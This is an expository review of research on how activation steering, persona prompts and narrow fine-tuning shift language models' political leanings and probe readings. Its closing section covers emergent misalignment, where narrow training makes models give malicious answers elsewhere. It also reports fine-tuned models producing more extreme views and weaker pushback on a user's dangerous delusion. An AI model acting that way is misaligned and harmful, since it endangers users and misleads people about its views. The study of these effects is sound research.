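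The researchers took each word's vector from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. When they instead averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the pattern was nearly the same, but the changes were about half as large. Some of the apparent change in the meaning of "welfare", for example, may therefore be the model's preparation for an approving or disapproving answer.

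### Spillover changes with the persona

If the new angles affect behaviour, steering should have different side effects under each persona. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the steering test for all 1,056 combinations of a steered axis and a different rated axis, averaging each result over 1,000 words. They compared how well three sets of angles predicted the side effects.

| Angles taken from | Spillover under liberal persona | Spillover under conservative persona |
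|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own angles gave the best predictions, but the opposite persona's angles also predicted fairly well, because most associations hardly differ between the two. A more direct test found that when two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one also tended to affect the other more under the liberal persona (*r* = 0.69). Changes in the angles account for about half the variation in how spillover changed.

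This test is harder to interpret than the piano test because the team steered the last token of the prompt, where the persona's effects were largest. Steering there acts so directly on the answer that they left out each axis's effect on its own scale, but the same problem could affect other scales. If the direction for "hard" contains some of the direction that makes the model write "strong", adding it could produce the word "strong" without changing how the model represents the thing it is rating. Repeating the persona test with steering at the tokens of the word being rated would show whether this explains the results.

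### What a truth probe reports under a persona

The associations a researcher finds in a model therefore depend partly on the point of view the model is prompted to take. If "hard" and "conservative" have a cosine of 0.39 under one system prompt and 0.08 under another, neither is the model's true value. A researcher who measures the cosine without a system prompt could miss an association that appears when a user asks for a conservative columnist's advice.

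The same problem affects probes for properties that seem more objective than politics. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. They then applied the probes to controversial statements under each persona.

The probes still worked on most ordinary statements. But for disputed factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe's median probability of "true" was 86 per cent with no persona, 98 per cent under the liberal persona and well below 50 per cent under the conservative one. The moral readings changed even more. For controversial actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 per cent under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67 and 97 per cent under the conservative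 one. The probes hadn't changed, so the persona must have changed the activations for the same statements.

Other role-play experiments found much smaller changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then took truth readings for statements that people accepted at the time but that are now known to be false, for example that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. The models played their parts convincingly, but the readings changed little. Even after the team fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers, readings for these statements rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

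The two results are easier to reconcile if a persona mainly affects questions on which people now disagree. The existence of the aether is settled, like the ordinary statements in the political study, and probe readings stayed mostly the same for both. It may also matter where the activation is read. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read it just before the model's answer, when it may also contain information about what the model will write. The "truth" probe used by Kozlowski and colleagues could therefore partly be detecting that the model is about to write "yes".

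A model can also change its point of view without a system prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a scripted conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B. At the start, a linear probe classified answers denying that the model has subjective experiences as factual. By the end, it classified answers claiming such experiences as factual, while its readings for basic science questions changed little. Steering along one direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. An association between politics and taste might therefore appear only after several turns, and a test that asks single questions would miss it.

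### Historians and business people take a political test

The studies above either steered models by hand or told them which political side to take. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether personas with mostly nonpolitical descriptions also change a model's politics. They had seven open-weight models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test while playing each of 200,000 synthetic characters. The test scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian.

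The researchers grouped the characters into 15 themes by how similar their descriptions were, and compared each theme with the model's average over all characters. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined most closely, history characters more often scored to the left on economics, and business characters to the right. Characters with political themes moved towards opposite extremes.

The largest differences came from a few statements, mostly about economics. History characters agreed more than average with statements in favour of regulating companies and against treating drinking water and land as commodities. Business characters agreed less than average with the statements about water and land. This pattern looks like a set of specific associations with business and history. It would be hard to produce by moving the model along a single left–right direction that affected every answer equally.

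Some descriptions contain obvious political cues, so an interest in history alone may not be what moves a model left. Bernardelle and colleagues give the example of a history student interested in anarcho-syndicalism. They didn't remove such descriptions before comparing the themes, so a few socialists among the historians could account for some of the difference. They also measured only answers, so the results don't show whether overlapping features or an inference about the character produced those answers.

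In the study, Llama 3.1 70B's answers covered 49 per cent of the space of possible positions on the test, compared with 35 per cent for the 8B version. Differences between themes were also more pronounced in the larger models. The 70B model may be hard to steer by editing its activations, but a description of a character changes its answers more than it changes a smaller model's. This fits Kozlowski and Boutyline's view that weak steering effects don't mean weak associations.

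Adding the explicit label "left-libertarian" to the descriptions unexpectedly moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. American writers often use "libertarian" for supporters of free markets, so the models may have responded more to that association than to the word "left". Qwen2.5 7B shifted the most, and it moved further right with "left-libertarian" than with "right-authoritarian".

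### From steered answers to ordinary ones

The steering experiments show that moving an activation along one axis tends to move judgments on aligned axes, but not that anything moves the activation this way when a model answers an ordinary question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that an intervention supports claims only about its own effects under the conditions tested.

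The size of the intervention is one reason to doubt steering results. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the activation changes that occur when a model does a task from examples in its prompt. The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural changes at the same layer for turning verbs into the past tense, and 26 times as long for translating English into Spanish. When the researchers shrank the vectors to natural size, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

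They tested only one task per model, and the natural computation may be spread over several layers and tokens. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that a change that affects the model's output at a large steering strength also matters at the sizes that occur without steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline didn't choose their steering strength to match how much activations normally vary. In the worked example, steering added 3.3 units of "hard". If an ordinary prompt added only 0.3 units, a cosine of 0.39 would raise the reading for "conservative" by 0.12, compared with 1.29 under steering.

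A model's political feature may also be inactive when it answers questions about other subjects. A model can consistently give left-leaning answers about taxes without its liberal feature being active when someone asks for a song. An overlap between politics and music would then not affect which song it chooses. A persona prompt or fine-tuning might keep the political feature active across subjects, which would make spillover more likely than in the model's default answers.

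The persona study contains some evidence against a simple link between the angles separating a model's concept axes and its default opinions. With no system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, yet its liberal–conservative axis was almost at right angles to its good–bad axis. A general association between "liberal" and "good" at that layer therefore can't explain the lean. The model may have learned separate opinions about abortion, guns and climate change, as the truth-trained reward models seem to have done for unions and taxes.

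Spillover also seems less regular when researchers steer broader behaviours instead of ratings of single words. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures the side effects of steering on several kinds of safety-related behaviour. In its tests, steering meant to reduce false statements moved different models' political views in opposite directions. An association learned from text should mostly have moved them the same way, so a more likely cause is accidental overlap, or irrelevant material in the steering vectors.

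A broader survey of side effects could show how often the adjective results generalise. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a survey of how steering a model towards one behaviour affects 67 behaviours, across three models. It notes that a side effect can appear only if the prompt allows for it. For example, asking a politically steered model only about policy would not show whether its holiday recommendations had changed.

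Interference too small to matter on most questions could still affect a choice between two nearly equal options. The shift in underlying scores that took Graham and colleagues' model from 47 to 58 per cent "starboard" would have raised a probability of 95 per cent only to about 97. A slight overlap with politics would therefore be easiest to detect in questions with no right answer, such as which way to turn or which song to play.

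## Fine-tuning on one narrow subject and the political shifts that follow

Few people outside research steer a model's activations, but companies routinely fine-tune models on narrow subjects of their own.

### From one political subject to the others

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration on models that are now obsolete. The team had GPT-4 write roughly 1,000 questions on each of six subjects: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one subject, leaving out questions that touched on the other five, and tested the models on all six.

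GPT-4 labelled each new answer left, neutral or right, and the score was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. GPT-3.5 scored −0.78 on the economy before fine-tuning and 0.84 after training on right-leaning answers about race. Even mild training answers could have a large effect. GPT-4 labelled only 35 per cent of the "right-leaning" science answers as right-leaning, and most of the rest as neutral. But after training on those science answers, GPT-3.5 gave right-leaning answers to 91 per cent of questions about guns, up from 33 per cent.

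Small amounts of data were often enough to shift a model's political stance. Fine-tuning on 100 answers about gender strongly shifted Llama 2's stance on race and the economy, although 100 right-leaning answers about gender hardly changed its stance on immigration. Mixing 1,000 political answers into about 50,000 ordinary ones still produced a substantial shift.

These scores probably overstate how political the models became in normal use, because the prompt asked them to answer from a specific political position. The shifts also didn't always go in the expected direction. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on right-leaning answers about immigration moved it left on guns, from −0.06 to −0.25, because many of its right-leaning answers on guns became neutral.

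Later work reproduced the effect across topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Wu (2025) reduced it by 20 per cent on average by inhibiting certain neurons during fine-tuning. But all six of Chen's subjects are political, and Americans' opinions on them tend to correlate, so a shift from race to the economy is less surprising than one from music to criminal justice.

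### Training data that would pass a review

Graham and colleagues looked for political shifts after training on data that a company might use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each version of the following datasets.

| Subject | Examples | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 200 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Business and finance | 62 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
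| Favourite music | 100 | Prefers country; prefers pop, indie and hip-hop |
| Taste in music | About 150 | Classical connoisseur; open to all music |
| Food safety | 100 | Scientific; accurate in a wellness tone; pseudoscientific |
| Workplace policy | 50 | Stresses diversity and inclusion |
| Food supplements | 50 | Sales copy |

Anthropic's Claude models wrote the answers. For economics, they were told to write dry academic prose and leave out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. On the question of the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer stresses that wealth is concentrated at the top. Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check.

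Data can pass moderation and still be political. Lower taxes on capital are a partisan cause in America, and the workplace answers express opinions on pronouns and remote work. The music and food datasets come closer to having no evident political content.

### How far the answers moved

The team measured each model's shift on a subject as

Δ = mean lean after training − mean lean before training

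where GPT-4.1 rated the lean of every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A negative Δ is therefore a shift to the right. On criminal justice, the original model averaged 0.65. Right-leaning economics gave a Δ of −0.32, which took the average to about 0.33.

The mean shift across subjects was −0.186 for right-leaning economics and +0.168 for left-leaning economics. Both shifts are about 0.20 in size in other tables, which average ten ideological categories such as health, education and pre-1900 history. All ten categories moved in the expected direction for both versions. The 62 business questions produced roughly three quarters of the effect (−0.135 and +0.131), and the 50 workplace answers moved the model left by 0.152. When Graham and colleagues had judges from three other model families rescore the economics results, the pattern hardly changed.

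Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers also moved the model right, by about 0.05. Relative to that version, right-leaning answers shifted the model by about 0.15 and left-leaning answers by about 0.25. GPT-4.1 started left of centre, at about 0.58, and learning to present both sides would bring it closer to 0.5, so the shift from balanced answers needn't mean that economics is conservative.

### Holidays, shopping and food

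The effect extended to everyday topics such as planning a holiday or choosing food. The team also trained versions on the same economic arguments rewritten in a chatty assistant's tone, and these versions shifted much less.

| Category | Right, academic | Left, academic | Right, chatty | Left, chatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and education | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
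| Taste and values | −0.18 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Daily life | −0.12 | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| Social norms | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Technology habits | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Leisure and aesthetics | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Neutral control | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The neutral control consisted of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Answers to these questions shifted only slightly, which shows that training didn't push every answer to one side.

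A shift in these scores doesn't always mean that the model chose differently. The judge was told to look for implicit signals, such as whether an answer emphasised the individual or the group, so two models could recommend the same beach and the one that mentioned value for money might score further right. An academic economist's style may sound conservative whatever the model recommends. The chatty versions support this reading, because they contained the same arguments, but the right-leaning one had no clear effect on five of the eight everyday categories.

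In a second test, the model picked a letter instead of writing an answer. It chose between two short answers, one coded left and one right, in each of 159 pairs. Averaged over both orders of the options, the share of left-coded choices was 70 per cent for the original model. It fell to 42 per cent after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and rose to 86 per cent after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. On cultural taste, the share fell from 61 per cent to 45 per cent after the right-leaning fine-tuning and rose to 80 per cent after the left-leaning fine-tuning.

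The models' choices therefore changed as well as their wording. On this test, the chatty right-leaning version moved to 33 per cent, further than the academic one, so its tone had hidden a shift.

### Country music and criminal justice

The favourite-music datasets contain no policy content. Their answers, each one or a few sentences long, favour country over hip-hop in one version and the reverse in the other. Fine-tuning on the country version caused an average shift of about 0.22 to the right across the ten ideological categories, and the hip-hop version caused one of about 0.15 to the left. On criminal justice, the country version's shift was −0.30, almost as large as the shift from fine-tuning on right-leaning economics.

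Human-written questionnaires gave the same result. On the Political Compass Test, the original GPT-4.1 scored −8.4 on the economic scale and −8.1 on the social one, which is strongly left-libertarian. The country version scored +3.4 and +6.1, which is right-wing and authoritarian. The Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide, compares a person's answers to 38 policy statements with the positions of the parties. On this test, the original model agreed most with the Greens (86 per cent), and the country version with the AfD, the party furthest to the right (89 per cent).

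Graham and colleagues checked whether they had built their own stereotype into the data by having language models from six companies label the music answers and the forced-choice options without access to the intended labels. The models' labels matched the intended ones in 92 per cent of 3,107 judgments. The test directly measures the stereotype that language models have learned, which is the one that matters here, but it doesn't show how Americans would label the answers.

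The answers contained more than musical genres. One recommendation for children praised "real songs with real instruments" and added that the lyrics weren't filthy. A model could pick up social conservatism from this remark about decency without any link to country music. Training only on the names of songs or artists would separate the effect of such remarks from the effect of country music itself.

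Taste in music had a less consistent effect. The classical connoisseur moved the model right on personal relationships (−0.19) and social norms (−0.19), but left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10). The average shift across the ten ideological categories was only about −0.03. Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor doesn't correspond neatly to right-wing politics. In a conference poster on the same work, they write that the models seem to adopt specific personas and don't become purely right-wing.

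### Wellness advice

For the food-safety datasets, the judge scored answers from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). One version of the dataset gave accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. Fine-tuning on it raised the score by 0.48 on health and 0.53 on architecture and design, so a change of tone was enough to alter answers on distant subjects.

Here, though, the neutral control also moved, by +0.27 for the wellness version and −0.27 for the scientific version. The training seems to have changed how the model wrote about everything, including its answers to the hobbies questions. Some of the change went beyond style. When users described dangerous delusions, such as a delusional reason to stop taking insulin, the original model scored 0.74 for pushing back and the wellness version scored 0.58.

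The pseudoscientific version scored only 0.10. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell by 16 percentage points, while no other model's fell by more than about one, so general damage to the model may account for part of its behaviour.

### Extreme views

The team also wrote 85 prompts that invited far-right views and 85 that invited far-left ones. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

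| Version | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the model's resistance to leading questions from either side. Training on right-leaning economics raised the scores on both far-right and far-left prompts, and the far-left score rose slightly more. If only the model's ideology had shifted, the far-left score should have fallen. Training on balanced economics raised the far-right score as much as training on right-leaning economics did.

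The lean of the data still mattered. In a repeat of the far-right test with five answers per prompt, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced version 0.29 and the right-leaning version 0.40. By that measure, slightly over half of the rise came with any economics training and the rest came from the data's lean. General weakening also can't explain why the country music version had a much larger effect on far-right prompts than the other music version.

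### What training adds to examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues also put five training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. They told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, which explicitly encouraged it to generalise. Left-leaning examples moved the model left by about 0.15 across the ten ideological categories, roughly three quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved it right by only about 0.01, compared with 0.20 for fine-tuning, and in four categories they moved it slightly left.

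The team recommends this kind of prompting as an easy way to preview which direction fine-tuning will move a model. It worked for the left-leaning economics answers, but it would have given a company about to train on the right-leaning ones almost no warning.

The comparison also varies both the method and the number of examples. The prompt contained five examples, while fine-tuning used 200, four times each. At about 150 words per answer, all 200 would total about 30,000 words, which fits in GPT-4.1's prompt. Prompting the model with all 200 would show how much of the gap comes from changing the weights and how much from using more examples.

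### Starboard, but not east

The test of physical directions used 160 questions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, each asked 50 times. The table gives the percentage of choices that the team coded as right. Each range covers three versions of the economics training.

| Choice | Original | Right-trained | Left-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over left | 45 | 47–49 | 36–38 |
| Clockwise over counterclockwise | 59 | 63–66 | 46–53 |
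| Starboard over port | 47 | 58–62 | 35–47 |
| East over west | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All questions | 47 | 54–55 | 39–42 |

Nothing about markets is a reason to prefer one side of a ship, so the obvious explanation is that "right" has both a political and a spatial sense. Graham and colleagues suggest a shallow association between words, because preferences between east and west didn't change.

Even if the link is between words, the model must first have treated the economics answers as politically right-wing. The instructions for that data ruled out partisan language, so the model presumably didn't learn to repeat "right-wing" from the answers themselves. Its tendency to choose "right" at a fork in the road would then be a by-product of how it represents politics, because the same word names a political side and a direction.

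Starboard and clockwise complicate the account because neither word is used to describe conservatives. A political link could still extend to them through their meaning, since starboard is the right-hand side of a ship and a clock hand moves to the right across the top of the dial. But if the link started from the word "right", that word should have moved most. In the right-trained versions, it rose by only 2 to 4 points, while starboard rose by 11 to 15. In the left-trained versions, "right" fell by 7 to 9 points, while starboard hardly changed in two of the three.

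The choice between east and west is a weaker control than it seems, because all seven models chose east exactly 50 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random in, say, 2,000 answers, each share would typically have differed from 50 per cent by about one percentage point, and seven exact matches would be very unlikely. The answers were probably almost fixed, perhaps because the models always took the first option and the team had balanced the order. In that case, the team couldn't have detected a shift with these questions.

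The test also lacks a version trained on balanced economics, so it can't show how much these choices drift after any fine-tuning. The consistent gap between left-trained and right-trained versions is good evidence that the data's political lean affects the choices, but the results for individual word pairs are too irregular to show how.

A question could test whether the link depends on words or concepts by describing the options without naming a direction, for example as "the side of the hand most people write with" and "the other side". If right-trained models still favoured the first, the link would extend to the idea of the right-hand side; if not, it would probably depend on the words.

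A double meaning can't explain the rest of the results. Fine-tuning on English answers about country music changed the model's responses to German policy statements, though the two have hardly any words in common.

### Southern teams and coastal teams

Terry's sports experiment seems to conflict with these results, because its Southern and coastal versions changed in much the same way. Terry fine-tuned both versions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?", and each answer was a team name. One version had 99 Southern answers and the other had 98 coastal answers. College teams were listed once for each sport, so Clemson football and Clemson basketball were separate examples.

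Terry then asked each model to answer nine political questions, fixed in advance, with a rating from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability of each digit. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95 per cent of its probability on one digit. Both fine-tuned versions spread their answers much more widely. They often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original rated it at 5. They became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion, a combination that fits neither party.

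When Terry asked the models to explain their more radical ratings, many of the explanations made no sense or contradicted the rating. After rating gay marriage 1 out of 9, for example, the Southern version once defended marriage equality as a basic human right. Ratings like this are poor evidence that the model has acquired a political view. The original model nearly always explained its ratings coherently.

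### Why the two experiments might disagree

The favourite-music experiment is the closest comparison, since both trained a model on about 100 statements of taste.

| | Favourite music | Sports teams |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Questions | 100 different ones | One, repeated |
| Answers | A sentence or more, often with reasons | A team's name |
| Check on political coding | Six language models, without labels | None |
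| Political test | Hundreds of open questions, forced choices and three questionnaires | Nine ratings |
| Coherence afterwards | Mathematics score within 1 point | Many confused explanations |
| Result | Versions moved in opposite directions | Versions moved alike |

The length of the answers is a strong candidate explanation. "Atlanta Braves" indicates little about a speaker beyond a region, while a sentence that praises country music for its storytelling and calls hip-hop less real also shows an attitude. The longer answer gives a model far more evidence about the type of person speaking.

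The political coding may also have been too weak. Several Southern states are on the coast, and big Southern cities often vote Democratic. In the earlier study of how GPT-3.5 treated football fans, the politics of a team's real supporters explained only a small part of the variation between teams. Terry's prediction was reasonable, but nobody checked whether Qwen associated these lists of teams with opposite parties. An easy first step would be to ask Qwen to label the lists, as Graham and colleagues did with the music answers.

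Both sports versions also learned to state opinions. The original Qwen tended to say that an AI has no personal views, and Terry suggests that training it to name a favourite team may have removed this habit. That would change both versions in the same way, regardless of region. The music training presumably had this effect too. But the two music versions shifted by −0.22 and +0.15, so their shared shift is only about −0.04, and each version differs from it by about 0.19, in opposite directions. In the sports experiment, the shared shift was large and the difference between versions was small.

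The two experiments look more similar on the extreme-views test, where both music versions became more extreme on both sets of prompts. So although some of GPT-4.1's changes were related to the lean of its training data, others had little to do with it.

Loss of coherence could have hidden a political difference between the sports versions. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Terry's was 20 times as high as the one Graham and colleagues used for an open-weight model. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the higher rate doesn't prove that training damaged the sports versions.

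The repeated question may have added to the problem. When one question has 99 different correct answers, the best a model can do is give each about a 1 per cent chance. Qwen may have learned to spread its probability over many answers to any short question about its preferences, and it did roughly that with the political ratings. Terry mentions incoherence and the structure of the dataset as possible causes but didn't test them separately.

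Finally, nine ratings could easily be too few to detect a small effect. When Graham and colleagues repeated the music training on a smaller model, Google's Gemma-3 12B, the two versions differed by only 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. That would be about half a point on a scale from 0 to 9, which would be hard to see among answers as scattered as Qwen's.

The lack of detail in the answers and the repeated question seem the most likely causes, because they could explain both the missing partisan difference and the scattered ratings. Two more training runs would test this. One would shorten the music answers to a single word, "country" or "hip-hop", and the other would train Qwen on varied questions about sport, with answers that include reasons. If the music effect vanished and a sports effect appeared, the amount of detail in the answers would explain most of the disagreement.

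### Smaller models and diluted data

Training on economics also had a weaker effect on Gemma-3 12B. Right-leaning training answers moved the model's open answers right by 0.04, and left-leaning ones moved them left by 0.09. Balanced training answers moved them right by 0.06, further than the right-leaning ones did, so the lean of the data can't explain the rightward shift. The results were clearer on the forced-choice test, where Gemma chose left-coded answers 39 per cent of the time before training, 32 per cent after training on balanced economics answers and 21 per cent after training on right-leaning ones.

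The same problem appears for GPT-4.1 on the Political Compass Test. Training on academic, right-leaning economics answers moved its economic score from −8.4 to −4.0, but training on balanced economics answers moved it to −3.5. The chatty right-leaning answers moved it to +1.4. For academic answers, then, the test detects the effect of training on economics but not the added effect of a right-wing slant.

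Scores changed little on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. The score is how similar a model's answers are to Democrats' answers minus how similar they are to Republicans'. GPT-4.1 scored 0.047 before fine-tuning, 0.008 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics, and 0.072 after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. The country version scored −0.058, which means its answers were closer to Republicans'.

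These numbers are small partly because the score can't exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, and on many survey questions the parties don't differ much. On gun policy, where they do, the two music versions scored −0.23 and +0.23 in one survey.

Adding 200 generic examples about programming, productivity and everyday tasks to the 200 economics examples weakened the effect without removing it. The left-leaning version's average shift fell by half, to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten ideological categories. The right-leaning version's shift almost disappeared, at −0.02, and was significant only for the environment and for science and technology. Graham and colleagues think dilution weakens the right-leaning shift more because fine-tuning has to overcome GPT-4.1's original lean to the left.

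The results don't depend on AI-written text. The team also trained on questions and answers from the websites of American think tanks, 147 from the right and 92 from the left, and found average shifts of −0.07 and +0.11. That material was openly political and covered different subjects on each side, so it is weaker evidence of how far the effects of a narrow dataset can spread.

Repeating the training would help establish how large the effects are. The team trained each GPT-4.1 version once, so the margins of error reflect differences between test questions, not between training runs. Another run on the same 100 music answers might produce a somewhat different model.

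The researchers also chose the test categories by hand, so they could find only the shifts they thought to look for. Someone planning to use a fine-tuned model would need a broader search. They could, for example, have another model generate thousands of everyday choices and check which ones differ between the left-trained and right-trained versions.

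## Why training on one subject shifts others: the competing accounts

A model uses the same weights for every question, so training it on music could change its answers on criminal justice. Shared weights don't explain why training on a country-music fan's answers would move the model to the right politically. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for side effects of fine-tuning, nobody has properly tested them against each other.

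Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one narrow subject, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can make it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The training data needn't be harmful. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which training on purely aesthetic preferences had this effect.

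### Neurons that affect every political subject

The simplest account is that some neurons influence a model's stance on all political subjects. Training on race changes these neurons, so answers about the economy change too. Zhang and colleagues looked for such neurons in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and reduced cross-topic shifts by inhibiting some neurons.

They used the six political subjects from Chen and colleagues' data. For each subject, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the model, ran both over the same text, and compared every neuron's activation at each token of the answer:

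score = √( average of (activation in right version − activation in left version)² )

They then selected the top-scoring 5 per cent of neurons for each subject. Neurons selected for all six subjects counted as general political neurons and made up about 4.35 per cent of the model's feed-forward neurons. The other neurons selected for a subject counted as topic-specific and made up about 0.65 per cent.

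Nearly nine in ten of the neurons selected for one subject were therefore selected for all six. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but politics may not be the cause. Some neurons vary a lot whatever a model writes about, and these would score highly in a comparison of any two versions trained to answer differently. Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, close to where the model chooses its words. Comparing two versions trained to write in different nonpolitical styles would show how many of these neurons respond to politics in particular.

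To test what the neurons do, the team copied their activations from a version of the model trained to lean right into the original model as it generated answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on all six subjects, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mostly moved answers on their own subject.

The team then fine-tuned the models again on right-leaning answers, but blocked updates to the general neurons' output weights and biases. They measured how far the training spread to the other five subjects:

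spread = √( average of (stance after − stance before)² )

Stance runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The table gives the spread averaged over the six training subjects.

| Model | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

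Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as 20 per cent, but this seems to be the drop of about 0.2 on the stance scale. As a share of the original spread, the reduction was between 33 and 40 per cent, so roughly two thirds of the effect remained.

Some spread could remain even if every political neuron were frozen. A neuron with frozen output weights can still become more active, because earlier layers keep learning and change its inputs. Attention blocks can also learn part of the shift. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 25 per cent, which froze more neurons, left a larger spread in Llama 3.1 8B (0.58). The team attributes this to the looser cutoff separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger set should include all the neurons in the smaller one, so it is odd that freezing it blocked less. The model may have learned another way to produce the same answers.

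This account also doesn't explain why music would affect the same neurons as criminal justice, since the team tested only political subjects. Their prompts asked for answers with a political leaning, so a neuron that helps a model follow that instruction could be mistaken for a general political neuron.

Neurons may also be the wrong unit, because a single neuron often contributes to many features. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that removes directions linked to misalignment during fine-tuning. The method reduced emergent misalignment tenfold. The behaviour studied was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result is a reason to look at directions.

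### Strengthening a feature also strengthens its neighbours

According to *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), training on one subject can shift others because strengthening one feature also strengthens features whose directions are close to it.

A single layer is enough to show how this could work. Suppose the layer turns an input *x* into a hidden state *h* = *Wx*, where *W* is its table of weights. A training example rewards the model for having more of feature *i*, whose direction is *w*ᵢ. The change to the weights that increases this feature fastest is

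Δ*W* = η *w*ᵢ *x*ᵀ

where η sets the size of the step, and *w*ᵢ*x*ᵀ is a table of the products of every entry of *w*ᵢ with every entry of *x*. On a different prompt, with input *x*′, this changes the reading of another feature *j* by

η (*x* · *x*′) (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)

The first bracket measures how similarly the model represents the two prompts, so the effect of fine-tuning depends on how much a new prompt resembles the training prompts. Steering, by contrast, adds the same vector to any prompt. The second bracket is the same overlap that causes interference in toy networks.

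Suppose training raises a "country music" feature by 1 unit on questions about songs. A question about prison sentences that overlaps half as much with the song questions as they do with themselves would see the feature rise by 0.5 units. If the feature has a cosine of 0.3 with conservatism, the reading for conservatism on the prison question rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. During the original training, texts about prisons would have corrected a harmful side effect like this, but a fine-tuning dataset that contains only music has nothing to correct it.

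According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi's team used sparse autoencoders and found that training data was more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features were close to toxic ones. The team also used this distance to filter training data. But examples close to toxic features may simply contain worse advice. Closeness would then help identify harmful examples without being the reason the harm spreads. A fair test would compare examples that people judge equally harmful but that lie at different distances from the toxic features.

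*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for the role of similar prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. Before training, they measured how much each test prompt's activation overlapped with the main directions of the training prompts' activations. After training, they checked how well the shifts on the training prompts could reproduce the shift on each test prompt.

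Test prompts with more overlap shifted in more similar ways. Halfway through the network, at the last token of the prompt, the overlap accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. The relation was much weaker in the final layer, at 26 per cent, and also when the team averaged over all the tokens in a prompt. The team was measuring how similar the internal shifts were, not how harmful the answers became.

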